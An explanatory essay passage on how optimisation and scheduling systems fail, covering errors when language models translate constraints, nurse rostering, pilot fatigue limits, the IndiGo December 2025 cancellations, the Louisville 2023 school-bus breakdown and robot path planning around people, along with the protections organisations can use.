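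Within that group, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher, while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues think that using the interface more may help people score higher. The number of questions was not randomly assigned, so the pattern may also arise because more motivated people ask more questions and try harder.

The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the software had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the mistakes led to an unnecessary request for clarification or an answer that made the user ask again. These mistakes waste time, but users can see them. Fouilhé and colleagues had switched off the part of the system that turns new wishes into formal goals, so that everyone would solve the same problem. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to explanations of conflicts, but not how often the system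 would give them the wrong constraint or whether they would notice.

### Reading a constraint back

One safeguard is to translate each constraint back into ordinary language and ask the user whether it is right. Fouilhé and colleagues include this step in their design, although they didn't test it separately. In their example, a user asks for one package to arrive before another. The software restates this as a rule that the second package won't be delivered to Lopez until the first has reached Jones. The user never mentioned the destinations, so they can now correct them if the software guessed wrong.

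On the roster, the reversed constraint would read "If Ana works early, Ben works nights." A busy manager might approve it because it contains the right names and shifts. The language model might also repeat her original sentence instead of describing what it had written. Freuder described a similar experience in the discussion after Guns's post. He asked GPT for a typeset version of a paper it had just written, and got a condensed rewrite. He noticed because he had seen the original. The software could reduce this risk by asking a second language model, which hasn't seen the request, to describe the constraint.

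The manager can probably judge a roster more easily than a rule. The software could ask, "This rule lets Ben work nights while Ana works late. Is that all right?" She would say no at once. But the correct and reversed constraints disagree on only two of the six rosters, so an example chosen at random would miss the error two times in three. The software could have the language model translate her sentence several times, then look for a roster to show her that one version allows and another forbids. This wouldn't help if every translation contained the same mistake.

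### Testing on past rosters

The hospital could also test a new constraint on old rosters. It should allow the rosters that worked and rule out those that caused trouble. But the files mostly contain rosters that worked, which can show that a rule is too strict but not that one is missing or too loose.

The reversed constraint forbids one good roster, with Ana on the early shift, Ben on the late shift and Chen on nights. That roster has a total of 12, so the hospital may never have used it. The constraint also allows the bad roster with a total of 7, but the hospital has a record of the problem only if it once used that roster and wrote down why it failed. So somebody who knows the staff would have to add a few bad rosters to the test.

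### Limiting what the language model can change

Fixed tools prevent some errors altogether, as the school-scheduling experiment showed. Chen and colleagues tested their system with and without ready-made functions. Without them, o3's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 33.3% on questions about how to make an infeasible model feasible, and from 94.4% to zero on questions about how sensitive the result was to small changes. Both tasks require specialist knowledge of optimisation. On simpler questions about what would happen if a number changed, o3 was slightly more accurate when it wrote its own code (92.3%) than when it used the ready-made functions (87.2%).

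Tools can't guarantee that the language model has interpreted the request correctly. A tool that rules out a shift will still run if the model enters Chen instead of Ben. Tools can also lead the model to use the closest available option when none matches the request. If the roster software can only forbid shifts, the model might take Ben off nights completely. The best total would then be 10 instead of 9, and Chen would work a night that Ben could have covered. It would be better for the software to report that it can't express the rule and pass the request to a modeller.

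### Repairing a model that has no solution

Some translation errors leave the solver with no feasible plan. These are easier to notice, but a language model that tries to fix them may introduce new errors. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) inserted common mistakes into working supply chain models, such as a capacity limit that was far too low. They then had language models fix the mistakes, using a minimal conflict from the solver as a clue.

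A repair counted as successful if it made the optimisation model feasible and the new plan passed five checks based on supply-chain theory. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 22 general-purpose models, succeeded on 42.2% of the problems. A pair of much smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task succeeded on 81.7%, though this advantage might not extend to other kinds of mistake.

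About one in four repairs that made a model feasible failed the checks. For instance, raising a capacity limit may remove a conflict but let a warehouse order ten times as much as it can physically handle. Deleting Ben's refusal when all three people refuse nights would be a similar repair to the roster, but only the staff can say which refusal, if any, the manager can drop.

Ao and colleagues think companies would gain most from writing down what counts as a sensible plan, so that software can check plans against it. A hospital could do this for known rules about rest and qualifications. The checks would include Ben's arrangement with Ana only if somebody had already entered it correctly. A repair tool that runs only when the solver reports a conflict would never examine the reversed constraint, because the solver can still find a roster.

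## What happens when the model of people is wrong?

A mistranslated constraint can make a roster unsafe without the solver detecting it. Staff can also make a correct roster unsafe after the manager has published it. Software that predicts people's behaviour could help by planning for it. But organisations may use the prediction to cut the spare time, staff or distance that would protect people if the prediction were wrong.

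### A private swap

Suppose the manager wants to protect the worst-off person on the day when the rest rule keeps Chen off the early shift. The manager publishes a roster with Ana on the late shift, Ben on the early shift and Chen on nights, for a total score of 10. Chen then asks Ben to swap. The swap would lower Chen's score by five points and raise Ben's by two, bringing the total down to 7. Ben will want something in return, such as a free weekend, but Chen gains enough for both to come out ahead. But the swap breaks the rest rule by putting Chen on an early shift straight after a late one.

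The other two-person swaps from this roster give totals of 12 and 13, so only the swap that breaks the rule lowers the total. Once a solver has minimised a roster's total, any swap that lowers it further must break a rule. Staff who trade shifts to suit themselves will therefore tend to break the rules that inconvenience them most.

The swap can also cause a second mistake. The software's records show Ben on today's early shift, so it may also give him tomorrow's early shift. But he is working tonight, and would start the early shift just as his night shift ends. Both published rosters obey the rest rule, but the shifts people work break it twice. The hospital has to check its safety rules against the shifts people work as well as the published roster, and start each new roster from a record of who actually worked.

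A better approach than banning swaps is to let staff propose them through the software, which checks them against the hard constraints. Under a ban, someone who badly needs a different shift may call in sick instead. The software could also suggest the legal roster with a total of 9, which moves Ana to the early shift, Ben to nights and Chen to the late shift. Staff are less likely to think of this one themselves, because it needs three people to agree.

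### Duty limits and forecasts of tiredness

The rest rule is a crude protection against tiredness because it counts hours off duty, not hours of sleep. Airlines have the same difficulty with pilots. A legal duty limit caps a crew's working hours and sets a minimum rest. A predictive fatigue model estimates how tired each person will be from factors such as the time of day and how long they have probably been awake. Its estimates can differ for two duties of the same length, one starting at 9:00 and the other at 3:00, which a simple cap on hours would treat alike.

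A forecast becomes less reliable once a solver uses it to choose duties. Suppose the highest safe score on some scale of tiredness is 7, and the forecast is equally likely to be 2 points too low or 2 points too high. The airline is considering 200 duties:

| True score | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (safe) | 50 duties forecast at 4, accepted | 50 duties forecast at 8, rejected |
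| 8 (unsafe) | 50 duties forecast at 6, accepted | 50 duties forecast at 10, rejected |

The forecasts are right on average, but every duty the solver accepts is more tiring than forecast, and half of the accepted duties are unsafe. If the airline lowers the threshold from 7 to 5, it drops the 50 unsafe duties but has only the 50 safe ones left to build a schedule from. It also has to measure how tired crews really get to know how large the errors are.

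A duty limit doesn't depend on such a forecast, and an inspector can check the log to see whether the airline obeyed it. But a solver may schedule a large share of duties right up to the limit, and a limit that was safe when few crews worked the maximum may not be safe when most of them do, week after week. An airline could use both protections by scheduling only duties that the law allows and using the forecast to rule out some of those.

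### IndiGo, December 2025

A duty limit can also cause disruption if an airline isn't ready for it. India announced stricter duty and rest rules for pilots more than two years before they took effect. According to Hindustan Times' *IndiGo hit with record ₹22 crore fine for Dec chaos*, the country's largest airline, IndiGo, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between 3 and 5 December 2025, stranding over 300,000 passengers. IndiGo operates a little over 2,000 flights a day, so it cancelled about two in five over those three days.

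The aviation regulator's inquiry blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, deficiencies in software support, and weak management and operational control. IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise its crews' duty periods, which left very little time to recover from a delay. It also relied more on flying crews as passengers to where their next duty began, and on switching aircraft between flights.

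Most of the published findings are about decisions people made. Hindustan Times' *₹22cr fine, 50cr bank guarantee* lists violations including inadequate buffers in roster planning and a failure to balance commercial needs against crews' ability to work effectively. Business Today's *IndiGo flight disruptions* reports warnings to managers for lapses in manpower planning, supervision and roster management. The software's role is much less clear. *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026), from the state broadcaster News On AIR, doesn't list it among the causes. The accounts that mention it don't explain what was wrong with it, although the regulator's ordered reforms include better digital systems.

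A solver set to use crews as fully as possible will remove any spare time that the constraints don't protect, and somebody at IndiGo had to decide how much to protect. The term "over-optimisation" could wrongly suggest that an algorithm went too far. A better forecast of pilots' behaviour would probably have made little difference, because the rules had been public for two years.

The fine was ₹222 million, or 0.31% of IndiGo's annual profit. An aviation consultant told Hindustan Times that this was about the cost of employing 20 pilots. A reserve of 200 pilots would therefore cost about ten times the fine, so the fine alone gave the airline little reason to keep one. Cancelled flights, refunds and a damaged reputation probably gave it a stronger reason.

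The disruption also weakened the rules. The regulator gave IndiGo until 11 February 2026 to comply, and Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reports that the regulator deferred the second phase of the rules after the disruption. In October 2026, pilots' groups were still urging it to restore the weekly rest provisions. Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules* reports that IndiGo's managing director had asked for a review because the rules reduced productivity and raised costs. When the alternative is thousands of stranded passengers, a regulator can relax rules that a solver must treat as hard constraints.

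### Louisville, August 2023

Bus route planners in Louisville, Kentucky, depended on assumptions about how people would behave. The city's school district introduced new routes on 9 August 2023, the first day of term. Blad (2023) reported in *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* that the last child got home at 10 p.m. and that the district cancelled six days of classes.

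The most detailed account is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an outside review that the district commissioned. The district had ended the previous school year with 731 bus routes, but its staff expected to have only about 550 drivers in August. A new school choice plan was going to add another 100 to 125 routes. The district hired AlphaRoute, a company that plans bus routes and school start times, to find a schedule that needed fewer drivers. Its solution used 567 buses. Most drivers now had three runs each morning instead of the two they were used to.

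AlphaRoute asked the district how long various steps would take, and later noted different figures in the same spreadsheet:

| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Wait at a school before the next run | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |

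The district put a question mark after every answer except the wait between runs, so its staff were probably guessing. The lower figures made it easier to find a schedule with few buses but harder for drivers to keep to it.

Suppose a bus has an hour for each run and needs 48 minutes of driving. It makes ten stops and collects 40 children. With AlphaRoute's figures, the stops take just over 8 minutes and the run fits into the hour. With the district's figures, they take nearly 17 minutes, so the run takes almost 65 minutes and the next one starts late. The last column shows the share of buses that arrived after the bell on 9 August, among those with GPS data:

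| School start time | Lateness in the example | Buses late on 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 5 minutes | 45% |
| 8:40 | 9 minutes | 74% |
| 9:40 | 14 minutes | 82% |

The real buses show the pattern expected from delays that build up over a morning. Prismatic Services acknowledges that some of the late arrivals may be errors in the GPS data. The review also has no measurements of how long boarding took, so it doesn't prove that AlphaRoute's figures were too low.

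Other problems could have caused the same delays. Some drivers had to work in parts of the city they didn't know. Their route sheets had grown from about 12 pages to more than 30, and didn't explain how to get to the first stop. Prismatic Services estimates that at least 80% of the morning routes had no matching afternoon route, so drivers had to learn two sets.

The plan overestimated how many children would take the bus. It provided for all of the nearly 63,000 eligible children, although an average of about 50,000 had ridden the previous year, according to state figures. The district counted riders only once a year, and some of its staff thought the numbers had little value. With better counts, the district might have needed fewer buses and allowed more time for each run.

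### Who caused the delays?

The district had expected most of the routes in March and the rest in May, but received the final version on 17 July, about three weeks before term. It largely left out two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 pupils whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. Staff added the missing stops by hand.

AlphaRoute blamed the delays on 5,000 stops that were added without updating the travel times on some routes or adjusting the later trips by the same bus. Prismatic Services replied that many of the additions corrected AlphaRoute's omissions. Its estimates for these corrections add up to 5,018 stops, which would account for all the added stops. However, 3,000 of these are for the 1,500 pupils at their old schools, and that estimate seems to assume that no two pupils could share a stop.

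Both explanations may be correct. The children needed the extra stops, but adding them without recalculating the rest of the schedule made buses late. Like Ben and Chen's swap, the extra stops were reasonable changes that nobody had checked against the whole plan.

The parties still disagree about the late delivery. AlphaRoute says it delivered a final product in May and that the district asked for an entirely new one in June (Louisville Public Media, 2024). The reviewers concluded that the May files were incomplete. AlphaRoute accused the reviewers of a conflict of interest, and the district's staff accepted all but one of the recommendations but disputed several statements by the lead reviewer (Louisville Public Media, 2024). The spreadsheet and the GPS records are therefore better evidence than the reviewers' judgements about who was at fault.

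Prismatic Services blames the district as well as the contractor. District leaders kept the transport department out of most of the planning, although its director had asked to join. When principals saw the routes, 77% had many concerns. A few days before term, an internal report listed more than 70 schools where staff expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late, but the district still went ahead. One school's leaders had pointed out that some buses would arrive more than an hour after classes ended, and were told, in essence, to see what happened on the first day.

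With about 550 drivers, the district may have had no way to keep every promise it had made to families. If so, the short boarding times made an infeasible problem look feasible. A solver that reported "no feasible plan" in February would have forced the district to choose which promise to drop. By May 2024 the district had chosen to cut buses to magnet schools, which draw pupils from across the district.

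### Robots that notice surprising behaviour

A robot that works beside people can check its assumptions much faster than a school district can. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 0.25 metres per second and takes half a second to notice a nurse and stop. If she walks towards it at 1 metre per second, the gap closes by at most 0.625 metres in that time, so a robot that stops whenever she comes within 0.7 metres won't hit her, wherever she is going. This rule still relies on a model of people, but only of their top speed, so it fails if she runs. But the robot will keep stopping in a narrow corridor.

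A robot that predicts where she is going can plan a path around her instead. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe a method that also tracks how well the prediction is working. Their example is a small drone in a room where a person is walking. The drone's model gives each of her possible moves, u, a probability proportional to

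e^(βQ(u))

Q(u) measures how directly the move takes her to her predicted destination. If β is high, the model predicts that she will take the most direct path almost every time. If β is 0, it treats all her moves as equally likely.

Researchers often interpret β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. This makes more sense, because a person who walks around a coffee spill that the drone can't see is behaving rationally.

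Suppose Q is 0 for a step straight ahead and −1 for a step to either side. The drone considers two values of β, 5 and 0.5, and starts out 90% sure that 5 is right:

| | Probability that β is 5 | Probability that her next step is sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 90% | 7% |
| After one sideways step | 18% | 45% |

After she takes one surprising step, the drone's predictions cover a much wider area, so it keeps further away. If she then walks directly towards her goal for a while, its confidence recovers and it can come closer. The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually gives less weight to old observations.

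The planner looks for the most efficient path with an acceptable probability of collision. It also leaves room for the largest distance that disturbances such as wind could push the drone off its path. In their demonstration, Fisac and colleagues set the acceptable probability at 1%. A lower threshold would be safer, but the drone might find no path that meets it.

A 1% risk would be high for everyday use. A robot that ran this risk on each of 100 independent trips would have a 63% chance of at least one collision. The drone's true risk should be lower because it keeps replanning as the person moves. But the researchers point out that the 1% is only as reliable as the model, so the true risk could also be higher. In their example, the modelled person either stands still or walks at about 1 metre per second, so no value of β allows for someone who starts to run.

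This method is a good answer to the worry that relying on forecasts reduces the safety margin, because it widens the margin when a forecast fails. But the drone can't widen the margin until it has detected something unexpected, so the margin is still narrow when she takes her first sideways step. A hospital could therefore keep the fixed stopping distance as a hard limit and use the forecast to choose paths outside it. The robot would lose some efficiency in crowded corridors, but a wrong forecast could not bring it closer than the limit.

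### What each protection guarantees, and what it costs

A hard limit can't keep the buses running if drivers are missing, so an organisation will usually need several kinds of protection:

| Protection | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits outside the objective | The solver never trades the limit for a better score | Worse scores, and sometimes no feasible plan |
| Slack | Work continues as long as the reserve covers the absences or delays | Time and staff that often go unused |
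| Robust optimisation | The plan works in every case that the modeller has allowed for | A worse plan when nothing goes wrong |
| Staged rollout | A mistake affects only the first group | Delay, and two systems to run at once |
| Monitoring | No guarantee unless somebody acts on the results | Measurement, and some loss of privacy |
| Manual fallback | Essential work continues if the plan fails | Regular practice, and enough staff to run it |

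The value of slack depends on what goes wrong. In the earlier example, Ben's absences added an average of 4 points to each night he was assigned, so an on-call nurse is worth having if being on call adds fewer than 4 points to her own dissatisfaction. But a reserve that covers one absence doesn't help when all the nurses have flu. IndiGo had this kind of problem because the new rest rules applied to all its pilots at once.

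Robust optimisation means choosing a plan that stays feasible for every case in a given range. In the Louisville example, the modeller could require each run to work with both the shorter and the longer boarding times. Runs would then take up to 65 minutes, which is too long for start times 60 minutes apart, so each bus could make only two runs instead of three and the district would need 50% more buses. Alternatively, the district could space the start times 65 minutes apart and keep three runs per bus, but the last schools would start ten minutes later. Neither change would help with a delay outside the range, such as a driver who gets lost for half an hour.

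The district had planned a staged rollout, with start times changing at a few schools in August 2022, but cancelled this in favour of changing everything a year later. The first stage would have shown how long boarding took and whether drivers could follow the new route sheets. It might not have revealed the citywide driver shortage, because a district can borrow drivers from elsewhere for a small trial.

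Monitoring did find the problem in Louisville, but nobody acted on the findings. To avoid this, an organisation can decide in advance what result will stop the launch. For example, the district could have agreed in June to postpone the new routes if it expected late buses at more than ten schools. By July and August, families were already expecting the new timetable, so postponement was much harder to propose. A hospital should likewise decide in advance how many broken rest periods, counted from the shifts people actually work, will lead it to suspend a new rostering system.

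A manual fallback is useful only if it is feasible. Prismatic Services criticises the district for having no backup plan, but the old routes couldn't have been one, because there were 731 routes and only about 550 drivers. A simpler emergency plan, with fewer stops and with buses only for children who had no other way to get to school, might have worked. On the ward, the fallback might be a printed roster that covers nights and essential care and meets every rest rule, even if it doesn't meet most people's wishes. The manager would have to update it whenever somebody joins or leaves, and use it for a day now and then to check that it still works.
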